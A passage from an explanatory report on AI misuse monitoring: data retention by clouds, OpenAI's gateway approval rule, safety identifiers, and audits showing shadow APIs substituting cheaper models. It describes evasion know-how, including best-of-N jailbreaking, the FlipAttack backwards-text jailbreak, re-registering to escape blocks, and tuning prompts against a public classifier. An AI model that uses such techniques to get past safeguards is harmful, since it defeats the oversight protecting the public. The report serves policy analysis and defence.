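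| Automated checks by default | Classifiers and abuse logs | Real-time classifiers; review of stored text | Abuse detection, which AWS "may" use | Content filters, pattern detection, AI review | Anthropic's safety systems | Anthropic's classifiers for Covered Models |
| When a person may look | Default trigger not given; under Safety Retention, when flagged | When flagged, through approved reviewers | Fable: when flagged. Any model: suspected child abuse images | When flagged and automated review is unsure or unavailable | When flagged | Not established |
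| Who can opt out | Customers whom OpenAI approves | Eligible customers; for Covered Models only temporarily | Eligible customers; Anthropic decides for Claude | Managed customers or an eligible programme, with approval | Eligible customers; for Covered Models only temporarily | Covered Models: eligible customers, temporarily |
| What the developer receives | All traffic | All traffic | No stored prompts or answers | No prompts or answers | All traffic, plus contact and usage details | Stored text stays with Google; the rest not established |
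| Who can suspend a customer | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS | Microsoft | Anthropic; Microsoft's power not established | Not established |
| Wording current on | OpenAI: 23 Nov 2026 | Anthropic: 24 Nov 2026; Anthropic: 26 July 2026 | AWS: 23 Oct 2026; AWS: 4 Nov 2026 | Microsoft: April 2026; Microsoft: 1 May 2026; Microsoft: June 2026 | Microsoft: April 2026; Anthropic: 26 Nov 2026 | Anthropic: 26 July 2026; Anthropic: 24 Nov 2026 |

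### Special terms for the strongest models

Anthropic's terms for Covered Models apply on every cloud that sells them. They require storage for "at least" 30 days, which differs slightly from AWS's promise to keep text for "up to" 30. The clouds differ more in who holds the record. If someone misused Fable 5.1 through Bedrock, AWS would hold the prompts; on Google Cloud, Google would hold them, and in Foundry they would go to Anthropic.

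This division makes storing the text less useful. Anthropic introduced retention because some misuse is visible only across many requests and accounts. If someone splits a hacking campaign among the three clouds, Anthropic can read only the part that goes through Foundry. The companies could partly fix this by exchanging identifiers or classifier scores, but their documents don't describe any such exchange between clouds.

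OpenAI has no comparable list of models. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI committed to keep offering eligible customers zero retention for its most capable models. On Bedrock, AWS applies one rule to all of OpenAI's closed models, without singling out GPT-6 Astra, and eligible customers can request full zero retention. Microsoft says some advanced models may have stricter criteria for switching off monitoring, but doesn't name them. When Astra reached Foundry in September, Microsoft offered it through a Limited Access Program and announced no special retention terms. Anthropic's customers can therefore look up the basic retention rule by model, while OpenAI's customers also need to know which cloud they are using.

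### Why customers want less monitoring

Many customers have no right to share the information in their prompts with another company. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers in industries such as banking, healthcare and law, and relays their objections. If Anthropic stored their data, they would have to notify their own clients and update contracts. Rules on privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports also restrict who may read a document, and an Anthropic reviewer would not have the necessary clearance. Software companies objected because their source code is among their most valuable property.

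Some customers acted on such objections. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reported that Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule, although Microsoft sells the model to others. InfoQ quoted a consultant on Reddit who said that a big Dutch bank would not allow Claude through Foundry because of how it handles data. The consultant's account is anonymous and second-hand, but in late November Anthropic still offered Foundry customers a processing zone in the United States and none in Europe, which European customers had complained about.

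Storing data outside the United States can reduce monitoring in another way. OpenAI generally lets customers do this only if it has approved them for Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention, though in Europe two other forms of retention also qualify. So if a company stores its data in Japan for legal reasons, OpenAI will leave its prompts out of the ordinary abuse logs.

Limiting review to flagged text still exposes confidential material. AWS points out that safety filters cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, as when police analysts review threats or health workers process notes from crisis interventions. Such work is likely to trigger filters often, so a reviewer who opens flagged conversations would see some of the most sensitive material on the service.

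Deleting everything also makes misuse substantially harder to detect and investigate. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A provider could catch a crude version of this by counting flagged requests on each account, without storing any text. But a count doesn't help when every request looks harmless on its own, or when investigators learn of a new technique and want to know who has already used it.

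Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. If a bank is exempt from monitoring, a thief who copies its API key gets that exemption as well as access to the model.

The exemptions tend to go to large, identified customers. This makes sense if the main danger comes from strangers with new accounts, but a large customer may pass the model on to thousands of people whom the developer cannot identify unless it receives a safety identifier for each. Anthropic limits its temporary exemption for Fable to customers' own internal business applications, which removes much of this risk, but makes an exception for certain products built on Claude, which may offer zero retention to their own business customers.

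None of these documents compares how much misuse the companies catch with and without stored text, so customers can't tell from them how much 30 days of storage improves safety. The argument for retention is still plausible, because detecting the attacks that Anthropic describes requires records of more than one request.

### Leaving the logs with the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar compromises, in which the customer stores its text in its own cloud account and automated systems search it for patterns across many requests, without the developer's staff needing to read it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was testing its version, Private Safety Processing, with early customers. OpenAI's documentation listed it as an option by late November. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier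 Safeguards on 1 September and planned to introduce it in phases during the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without retention. AWS has set this arrangement to expire on 31 December 2026.

Anthropic's system checks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons, and sends alerts to the customer's security staff. OpenAI's system sends the full alert to the customer and also sends OpenAI the type and severity of the suspected activity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act.

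Anthropic's design suits a bank that wants to detect a rogue employee or a stolen key, because the warning goes to the customer. It offers less protection when the customer is the one misusing the model. Anthropic can still enforce its usage policy through its real-time classifiers, but it would have less evidence than an investigator with a month of stored text.

OpenAI's design gives the developer grounds to step in, but little evidence. OpenAI could suspend a cancer laboratory based only on a category and a severity score. The laboratory could appeal by sharing the relevant prompts, but that would reveal the material it had arranged to keep private. Both designs also depend on a dishonest customer being unable to delete or edit the logs before the software reads them, and neither announcement explains how the developer would prevent that.

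### Promises that outsiders cannot check

These documents show what a company may do, but much less about what it does. AWS states that it "may use" automated abuse detection, which would be true even if it never used any. An earlier version of the AWS Service Terms, archived by ConductAtlas, allows Bedrock to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect violations. Under that wording, AWS could store far more than it currently says it does without changing the contract. Microsoft explains its review process step by step but doesn't say how many conversations its staff read or how many customers it suspends. Without such numbers, outsiders can't tell how carefully the system is run or how often it wrongly accuses customers.

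Customers can verify a few details. An Azure customer with permission to switch off storage for abuse monitoring can look up an attribute called ContentLogging, which reads "false" once that storage is off, but the customer still has to trust that the attribute is accurate.

The companies' statements also leave unclear what AWS tells Anthropic about the use of Fable on Bedrock. Anthropic says that its enforcement systems apply to all traffic on Covered Models, wherever customers buy them. AWS says that it does not share stored prompts or answers with developers. These statements can both be true if AWS runs Anthropic's classifiers and passes on the scores, as AWS's June terms would have allowed. If AWS passes on nothing, Anthropic cannot learn from Bedrock that a customer it has banned from its own API is still using Fable there.

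## What gateways, hosts and applications are required to enforce

When a gateway calls the developer's own API instead of Bedrock, the developer receives every prompt, but all of them come from one account that may serve thousands of people. The gateway knows more about those people, so a developer that wants to remove one of them needs the gateway's help. In October 2026 OpenAI began requiring gateways to provide that help as a condition of supply.

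### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI announced its approval rule on 21 October, as part of the usage policies that took effect on 20 November. The rule covers any "model-access intermediary platform" and any other service that lets third parties use OpenAI's models directly. Apps that only use a model to power their own features are exempt, but they must still follow the rest of the policies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

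EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave model routers and AI gateways as examples of services that need approval. Approved partners must have protections that meet OpenAI's standards. They must also investigate suspected misuse, deal with what they find, and align enforcement across their services.

*OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI described two layers of protection. One is built into the model by training, so it works wherever the model runs. The other consists of the systems and people around the model, which on Huxiu's reading include filters, logs and investigators. A gateway can't remove a model's trained refusals, but it can easily weaken the second layer, for instance by hiding which of its users sent a request.

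It is unclear how far partners must coordinate enforcement. Huxiu takes the announcement to mean that if one gateway bans a user, the others must refuse that user too. EconoTimes' narrower wording could mean only that a gateway that bans a user from its API should also ban them from its chat app. Huxiu's reading would require gateways to share lists of banned users, or OpenAI to circulate one, and the usage policies contain no procedure for either.

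The policies also do not specify what evidence a gateway must submit or how long a review takes. According to Huxiu, OpenAI promised to base enforcement on documented behaviour and risk, and to reconsider a restriction if the partner's conduct or safeguards improve enough, but did not describe the process. OpenAI accepts appeals from people who think it has enforced its policies by mistake. A gateway that OpenAI refuses to approve might try to appeal, although a refusal may not count as enforcement.

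Little is publicly known about how OpenAI has applied the rule since 20 November. Its notice to customers, *We're updating our Usage Policies*, leaves existing agreements in force, including any express permissions they contain, so a gateway whose contract already allowed it to resell OpenAI's models could plausibly continue to do so.

### Which services need approval

A shop's chatbot is clearly exempt and OpenRouter is clearly covered, but many services are harder to classify. A chat app with a menu of models could claim that the models merely power its chat feature, but its users pick GPT by name and type whatever they like, which is close to direct access. Coding apps that let programmers choose a model are hard to classify for the same reason.

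Gateways also differ in whose account they use. Vercel, a web-hosting company, lets customers of its AI Gateway use models without an account at any other provider. It also supports "bring your own key", where the customer opens an account with the developer and the gateway forwards requests under the customer's key. OpenAI can then suspend one customer without affecting the others, so it has less need to vet the gateway, but the policy makes no exception for this arrangement.

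Some companies run a gateway for their own staff. *Attribute AI Spend to Teams and Apps*, by the gateway vendor Zuplo, describes how such a gateway gives each internal app its own key, which links every request to the app and its team. The gateway can also limit spending by app or team. Zuplo designed this for budgeting, but the same records would show which app sent a suspicious request. If only employees use the gateway, there is arguably no third party and no need for approval. This is less clear when a university opens its gateway to students.

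A gateway can also buy OpenAI's models from a cloud. Huxiu argues that OpenAI could still require such a gateway to get its approval. That seems right on Bedrock, where OpenAI's policy is part of the contract, but OpenAI would depend on AWS to find and suspend an unapproved gateway. In Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI may have no contract with the gateway.

Customers further down the chain may not hear about the approval rule. Databricks, a data company, has reproduced OpenAI's October 2025 policy in its documentation, so anyone who relies on that copy will miss the rule, which OpenAI added a year later.

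### How a safety identifier works

To block one of a gateway's users, OpenAI needs some way to tell them apart. It recommends safety identifiers, which work as follows, according to documentation from OpenAI:

1. The gateway or app takes something that it already uses to recognise a person, such as an email address, and hashes it. Hashing turns the address into a code that is hard to reverse. The same address always produces the same code, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning the address.
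2. The gateway or app attaches the code to each of that person's requests. Codes do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so an app that also generates images has to send the same code there separately.
3. OpenAI's classifiers sort requests by risk. If a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI can hold back the answer while it runs further checks. If the request passes, the user gets the answer late, and if it fails, the user gets nothing.
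4. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has violated its policies, it blocks the code. Every later request with that code returns an error.

OpenAI currently applies these restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, though it may change the criteria. Someone who uses a gateway to write scam emails may therefore never trigger them.

OpenAI can also act against the whole organisation that holds the API key. When an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The documentation describes this process for GPT-5, and the thresholds for later models may differ.

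Suppose a gateway has 100,000 users behind one key, and 50 of them misuse the model. If OpenAI revokes the key, it stops those 50 but also cuts off the other 99,950. With a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can block only the 50.

The result is worse if the gateway can identify only the apps that send it requests. Say the 100,000 people use 200 apps, each with 500 users, and each of the 50 misusers uses a different app. If the gateway sends one identifier per app, OpenAI has to block 50 apps to stop them, which cuts off 25,000 people.

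| What OpenAI blocks | Number of blocks | Misusers stopped | Other users cut off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The gateway's key | 1 | 50 | 99,950 |
| One identifier per app | 50 | 50 | 24,950 |
| One identifier per person | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The last row assumes that OpenAI receives a separate identifier for each person and blocks only the 50 misusers. If it also wrongly blocked one in a thousand honest users, about 100 would lose access, twice the number of misusers. OpenAI says that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. The gateway could presumably restore an innocent customer's access by issuing a new identifier, but it would have to decide which customers are innocent.

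### Why blocked users can come back

Someone misusing a model can get a new code without anyone's permission by registering with a different email address. The code comes from the user's account, so the person then looks like a new user to OpenAI. If it takes OpenAI 20 harmful requests to block someone, a person who opens ten accounts in turn can send 200.

OpenAI tells its customers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, but leaves the method to them. A gateway could compare a new customer's payment card or device with those of blocked users, or ask for a phone number. Each check makes it harder for blocked users to return, but also inconveniences honest customers and requires collecting more personal data. A gateway that offers free sign-ups with only an email address will struggle to keep blocked users out.

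A user who moves to another gateway may also look like a new person to OpenAI, because the same email address will produce a different code unless both gateways hash it in the same way. A shared method would let OpenAI recognise the person on both services. But if the method were simple and publicly known, anyone with the codes and a list of email addresses could hash the addresses and identify the users whose codes matched.

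All this assumes the gateway is honest. A dishonest one could attach a new code to every request, so that no user built up a record. OpenAI might notice that the gateway's users never seemed to return and could suspend the whole account. The risk of suspension also gives honest gateways a reason to keep blocked users out, since OpenAI warns that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

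OpenAI has much more information for enforcing its rules when people use its own products. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes using classifiers, blocklists and other tools to search both content and behaviour for signs of misuse. *Transparency and content moderation* lists responses ranging from a warning to closing the account, depending partly on how serious the violation is and whether the person has broken the rules before. When people use OpenAI's models through a gateway, OpenAI can build a similar history for each user only if the gateway gives each one a stable code.

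For API customers in general, the documentation describes safety identifiers as "recommended but not required". This is odd if OpenAI's main aim is to trace misuse to individuals, although OpenAI may impose stricter terms on gateways it approves. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) provide another incentive. Customers must ensure that their users follow the API documentation, and they lose OpenAI's protection against some copyright and similar claims if they don't use relevant safety features. That might persuade a company to keep a copyright filter on, but it gives the company little reason to help OpenAI find someone asking about pathogens.

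### What Anthropic and OpenRouter require

Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited customers from reselling its services without its express approval well before OpenAI announced its rule. In practice, both companies require a gateway to get the developer's permission, but OpenAI adds a review procedure and states publicly what it expects partners to enforce.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), Anthropic's latest policy change, from 12 November, excludes companies that are majority-owned or controlled from a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude, wherever they operate. To enforce this, a gateway has to find out who owns its business customers. A safety identifier does not help, because it links requests from the same customer without identifying that customer.

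As of 2025, OpenRouter's terms passed developers' rules on to its customers by requiring them to follow the terms of the models they used. Its API had an optional field for a stable code identifying each end user. OpenRouter did not store prompts by default, which could make the duty to investigate hard to fulfil. If OpenAI reported a suspicious user, OpenRouter could check the account and the volume of requests, but it might have no text to read. OpenAI might have the prompts in its logs, so the two companies would need to combine their records.

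Other gateways advertise anonymity. Justin Sun, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Tron, launched b.ai in May 2026 with blockchain logins and anonymous payment. Huxiu reports that b.ai had more than two million users by early July and handled as many as 18.7 billion tokens in a day. Huxiu argues that anonymity and accountability are incompatible, so b.ai must either change drastically or stop offering GPT.

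A safety identifier needs no real name, so b.ai could create one by hashing the address of a user's cryptocurrency wallet. OpenAI could then block that wallet. But anyone can create another wallet in seconds for free, so b.ai would need some other way to recognise a person it had blocked.

### When the host is the only gate

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't use any of these controls on the hosts that run it. Meta's licences for its Llama models set limits on use, but if a host ignores them, Meta has to take legal action. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that does not restrict what people use the model for. A host that runs R1 has to obey the law but can otherwise set its own usage policy.

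Hosts commonly prohibit illegal and harmful uses in their own terms, but they need a way to detect violations to enforce these bans. In 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, that can help. The host writes a policy in ordinary language and gives it to the classifier along with the text to check. The host can ban a new kind of request by editing the policy, without retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test of whether the classifier, given several policies at once, judged the same text correctly under all of them.

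Running a large classifier on every request would be expensive for a host that competes on price. OpenAI reduces this cost in its own products by checking text in two steps. Small, fast classifiers flag text that might concern a sensitive subject such as biology, and a slower reasoning model then examines only the flagged text. A host could do the same, using gpt-oss-safeguard as the slower model.

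Publishing the classifier also helps people who want to get around it. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Fortune (2025) that open safety models can help "attackers as well as defenders". An attacker can test prompts on a private copy until one gets through, then send it to a host that uses the same classifier. A host can make this harder by keeping its written policy secret and watching for accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter.

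A bigger problem is that hosts have little reason to pay for any of this. A gateway that sells access to GPT could lose that access if it ignores misuse, but a host with its own copy of the weights doesn't run that risk. OpenAI's approval rule probably does not cover hosts that run its open-weight models either, because the usage policies govern OpenAI's services and these hosts use only the model weights.

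Gateways could put some pressure on hosts, since they choose which ones receive requests. OpenRouter, for example, could refuse to send traffic to a host without a misuse filter. Privacy already gives it a reason to choose hosts carefully, because a large experiment found customers' prompts leaking from inference hosts. But a stricter gateway would have fewer hosts available and might have to charge more.

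### Who owns the gateways

On 19 August 2026 the payments company Stripe confirmed a deal to buy OpenRouter, the best-known gateway. Stripe did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at $7.5 billion or at more than $8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*). Investors had reportedly valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion in May (Fortune, 2026, *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter*), so even the lower figure implies an almost sixfold rise in about three months.

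Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter could make it harder for blocked users to return. Online shops use Stripe to detect stolen cards and repeat fraudsters, and OpenRouter could use the same signals to recognise a banned customer with a new email address. Neither company has announced a plan to do this, and both have presented the purchase as a way to help businesses spend less on AI. Alex Atallah, OpenRouter's chief executive, said developers need a "neutral layer" to manage many models (*Stripe to buy OpenRouter*, The Indian Express).

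OpenRouter's neutrality may be harder to judge under its new owner, Stripe, which has processed payments for OpenAI since 2023. OpenRouter ranks and routes OpenAI's models against those of other developers. Stripe's business with OpenAI need not affect routing, and OpenRouter has said its existing commitments will not change. But customers usually can't see why a router picked one supplier over another.

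Most other gateways belong to companies with a different main business, such as the web host Vercel and the network company Cloudflare. In China, Fu Sheng, head of the app maker Cheetah Mobile, launched EasyRouter in May with more than 40 models at 15% below list price. Fu says that EasyRouter buys directly from official sources and is a certified partner of Google Cloud and AWS. Huxiu therefore considers EasyRouter the kind of company that could apply for OpenAI's approval.

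### Safety or revenue

OpenAI says the approval rule is meant to keep its safeguards consistent wherever people use its models. Huxiu thinks OpenAI also wants to win back revenue from unauthorised resellers without driving their customers away. Many of these resellers get their capacity from pools of stolen, leaked or heavily discounted accounts, so they can sell access at 5% to 30% of the official price. Huxiu compares the rule to the classical novel *Water Margin*, in which the imperial court recruits outlaws it has failed to defeat.

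Protecting revenue probably explains only part of the rule. People who sell stolen accounts were already breaking the rules and are unlikely to apply for approval. OpenAI can now act against them for selling direct access without approval, so it no longer has to prove where the accounts came from. But the gateways most likely to apply are those with real names and contracts, and some of them take little revenue from OpenAI. OpenRouter, for example, charges the developers' own prices and adds a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit.

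OpenRouter also threatens OpenAI by letting customers switch easily to Claude or a cheap Chinese model. The power to approve gateways gives OpenAI leverage over companies that make switching easy, which it could use to demand better safeguards, or to ask for customer data and favourable placement. Nothing in the usage policies limits the conditions OpenAI can attach to its approval.

The same update also restricts the use of OpenAI's outputs to train competing models. Infobae (2026) links the change to a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had disclosed three weeks earlier. Gateways handle outputs in bulk, so approved partners could help OpenAI detect such campaigns. The restriction protects OpenAI's business, but OpenAI also argues that a model trained on its outputs can acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Both motives for the rule are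 credible.

The rule is likely to favour large gateways, whatever OpenAI intends. Suppose the required safeguards and investigators cost $500,000 a year. A gateway that handles $1 billion of customers' spending and charges OpenRouter's 5.5% fee earns $55 million, so compliance would take less than 1% of its income. A gateway that handles $5 million at the same fee earns $275,000, which would not cover the cost. For similar reasons, Huxiu expects approval to protect established companies such as OpenRouter from competition.

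OpenAI could reduce the disadvantage by scaling its demands to a gateway's size or by providing the monitoring tools itself. Publishing its criteria, how many gateways it refused and why would also make it easier to believe that safety is the main purpose. Approving small gateways with good safeguards while rejecting large ones without them would be good evidence of that. Rejecting gateways that have sound safeguards and low prices would strengthen Huxiu's explanation.

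A gateway that fails the review can still sell other models. Its users would lose access to GPT, but those who wanted help with something dangerous could use the same account to try a model with published weights.

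## Experiments that test whether intermediaries keep their promises

A company that resells a model promises, at least by implication, to supply the model on its price list and to treat prompts as its privacy terms describe. Customers can rarely check either promise because they see only the model's answer. A small, cheap model sold under a famous name can still write a good email, and an answer looks the same whether or not someone copied the prompt along the way. Researchers have found ways to test both promises from outside. The most detailed test of whether resellers supply the right model is an audit of unofficial resellers. To test how prompts are treated, a security company sent out nearly two million prompts with secrets planted in them.

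### Finding the shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether shadow APIs deliver the models they advertise. The audit first appeared in March 2026 and has since been revised.

The team began with papers that two large AI conferences, ICLR and ACL, had accepted in 2024. Of these, 2,113 came with public code, and 92 of the projects used a language model through an API. In 21 of the 92, the code sent requests to a shadow API. This is easy to spot because a programmer switches to a shadow API by replacing the developer's web address and keeping the model's name. The team then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the same addresses. They collected new addresses from the projects they found and repeated the search until they found no more.

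By December 2025, Zhang and colleagues had identified 17 intermediary services that appeared in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The papers that used the most popular service had more than 5,900 citations between them. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and some other developers do not sell access. Zhang and colleagues object to publishing results under a model's name when nobody has checked which model produced them, but they don't treat using such a service as misconduct.

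A service counted as a shadow API only if it sold access under its own keys, did not document where it got the model, and bypassed the developer's regional restrictions. This definition excludes Azure, OpenRouter and any relay that forwards a customer's own key, so the results don't show whether those providers serve the right model. The search also found only services that researchers use, and other customers may buy elsewhere.

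Buyers would have little recourse if something went wrong. The team could not verify the identities of the individuals running 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the latest revision. Starting a service seems to take little skill, since 11 of the 17 were built on OneAPI or similar free software, which already handles keys, routing and resale.

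### What happened to the scores

The team chose three services, labelled A, E and H, for in-depth testing based on their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They bought access to eight models by OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek from each service, which gave 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service). They put the same questions to the official and shadow APIs, with the same settings, and averaged the results of three runs.

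On mathematics and science, scores through E stayed close to the official ones, averaging 2.64 percentage points lower. Scores through H averaged 6.46 points lower, and scores through A averaged 9.81 points lower. These averages include some much larger drops, such as on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, where Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points lower through A than through Google.

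Accuracy fell further in medicine and law, by an average of about 15 to 17 points at all three shadow APIs. Gemini-2.5-flash accounted for much of the drop. On MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam, it got 83.82% right through Google's API and about 37% through each shadow API. Its score on a test of legal reasoning fell by 40 to 43 points. Someone who read Google's published scores and then built a medical app on one of the shadow APIs would have had a far less accurate product than they expected.

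The three services failed in a similar way, each agreeing with Google's API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the MedQA questions. This suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or the same setting, but Zhang and colleagues point out that accuracy figures alone can't establish what it was.

### Fingerprinting a model

A low score shows that the customer got worse answers, but not which model wrote them, so the team used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap. It sends a fixed set of questions that different models tend to answer in recognisably different ways. It converts the answers into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map, and reports the model with the nearest stored position as the match. Even a genuine model is some distance from its own stored position, because its answers vary. For example, GPT-5-mini bought directly from OpenAI had an average distance of 14.57.

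Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their distance from it was more than 1.25 times the official API's. The table lists the eleven mismatches and the likely effect of each on the seller's costs, judging by the models' sizes and official prices.

| Sold as | Closest match | Service | Likely cost to the seller |
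|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | A, E | Lower |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | H | Lower |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model | H | Lower |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the long reasoning | A, H | Lower |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier version of the same model | A | Unclear |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, its larger sibling | A | Higher |
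| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, its larger sibling | H | Higher |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash, its successor | A, E | Higher |

Six of the eleven fit the obvious motive of charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one. Four don't, because the model LLMmap identified would normally cost the seller more than the one it advertised. In those cases, the seller may have stopped offering an old model and quietly passed requests to a newer one, or LLMmap may have confused two closely related models.

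To measure LLMmap's error rate, the team built six endpoints, three genuine and three that secretly used another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce less than one false flag on average, so random error is a poor explanation for eleven. But the trial covered only three kinds of substitution. A reseller that adds hidden instructions to every prompt could shift a genuine model's fingerprint, and LLMmap can only identify models in its collection. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that a match supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it, and they don't extend the result to the 14 services they did not test in depth.

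The fingerprints also do not explain the largest fall in accuracy. Gemini-2.5-flash lost more than 46 points on MedQA, but its fingerprint matched the right model at all three services. Ordinary tests can miss a substitution. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini at H, scored 42.93% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 44.61% for GPT-4o-mini, so a customer who checked a few such questions would have learned very little about which model was running. The two differed clearly only on competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%.

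### Testing whether two sources differ

*Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) introduced another method, which checks only whether two services give the same mix of answers, regardless of the model's name.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a tester asks the official API to name a fruit 100 times and gets "apple" 60 times. The tester then asks the reseller 100 times and gets "apple" 40 times. The gap of 20 might be luck, since model outputs are partly random. To check, the tester pools all 200 answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 100 and counts the apples in each. Over thousands of shuffles, a gap of 20 or more appears less than 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If the reseller had returned "apple" 55 times, more than half of the shuffles would produce a gap of 5 or more, and the test would not detect a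 difference.

Real answers are longer than one word and rarely repeat exactly, so the test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao and her co-authors got good results by comparing answers character by character. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, the sources probably differ. The usual threshold is 5%, so the test wrongly flags about one in twenty pairs of identical sources.

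Zhang and colleagues ran 66 of these tests on the three shadow APIs. Service A differed from the official API in 19 of its 22 tests, H in 14 and E in 7. If all three services had been faithful, about three of the 66 tests would, on average, have shown a difference by chance.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The equality test missed 18.67% of substitutions on the team's own trial endpoints, mostly because a close substitute can write very similar text. Gemini-2.5-pro at service A matched its fingerprint and passed the equality test on the AIME problems, yet its score on those problems was 40 points below Google's. The tests may have used too few samples or been insensitive to whatever had gone wrong.

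### Hosts that run published weights

When a developer has published a model's weights, a tester can run them and compare the output with an endpoint's, without needing the developer's API. Gao and her co-authors did this for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints gave a different mix of answers than Meta's weights did.

The hosts of these 11 endpoints were not necessarily dishonest. A host may round the weights to fewer digits (quantisation) so that the model fits on cheaper chips. It may also have fine-tuned the model or formatted prompts incorrectly. Some of these changes make no practical difference to most users, but customers usually don't know about them, and two hosts that advertise the same model can sell different things. The hosts and models have changed a good deal since 2024, so 11 in 31 is not a reliable estimate for today.

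Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began checking hosts itself in 2025. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends the same requests to Moonshot's own API and to other hosts of Kimi K2. It compares when the model uses a tool, such as a search engine, and whether the model writes the instruction in a valid format. Small errors matter because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Moonshot publishes the comparison, so a careless host can lose customers.

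A host that wants to cheat could recognise the test requests and answer only those with the real model. It could also send a fraction of all requests to a cheaper model. If that fraction is one in twenty and a tester asks eight questions, the chance that all eight reach the genuine model is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%, so the tester would usually see nothing suspicious. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Will Cai and co-authors, 2025) examines tricks of this kind and concludes that tests based only on text are weak against subtle or adaptive substitution. Tests do better when the host also reveals the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word, but many hosts don't offer these, and a dishonest host has good reason to withhold them.

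### When the safety test describes another model

Developers test a model's safety before release, usually with their filters in place, and publish the results. A customer who pays for GPT-5 but receives a small open-weight model gets neither the weights nor the filters that those results describe.

Zhang and colleagues measured this by sending harmful requests to GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-Chat through both the official APIs and the three shadow APIs. They disguised the requests with four known jailbreaks. For one of these, FlipAttack, they wrote the request backwards and told the model to decode it. Another model then graded how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 1.

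The differences went in both directions. With FlipAttack, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs, so a researcher using one of these services would have thought the model safer than it was. With a different jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored higher through service A (0.04) than through OpenAI (0.02). Both of those scores are close to zero, so Gemini's drop of about 0.23 is much better evidence that the services mislead researchers.

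A lower score on a shadow API may reflect a weaker model rather than better safeguards. A model that can't decode a backwards request can't answer it, and the same services also did badly at medicine. A weak substitute could still hinder someone seeking help with a weapon. Substitution also complicates estimates of how many people in restricted countries use frontier models, because some who pay for one apparently receive something else. But honest customers who rely on the developer's safety tests may be using a model those tests didn't cover, and safety researchers who bought access this way may have published findings about the wrong model.

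### Planting secrets in prompts

The second promise, that an intermediary will keep prompts private, is harder to test, because a thief can copy text without altering the answer. HD Moore, the chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, tested it with canary tokens, which are secrets that no legitimate system has a reason to use. Any use of one shows that a person or their software has read the text containing it. Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) reports that three providers were breached, prompts were stolen and zero-retention settings were ignored.

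From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that each prompt carried unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty AWS accounts. The team put each secret into only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which cites Ars Technica. If someone later tried a key, the team could trace it to that prompt and provider.

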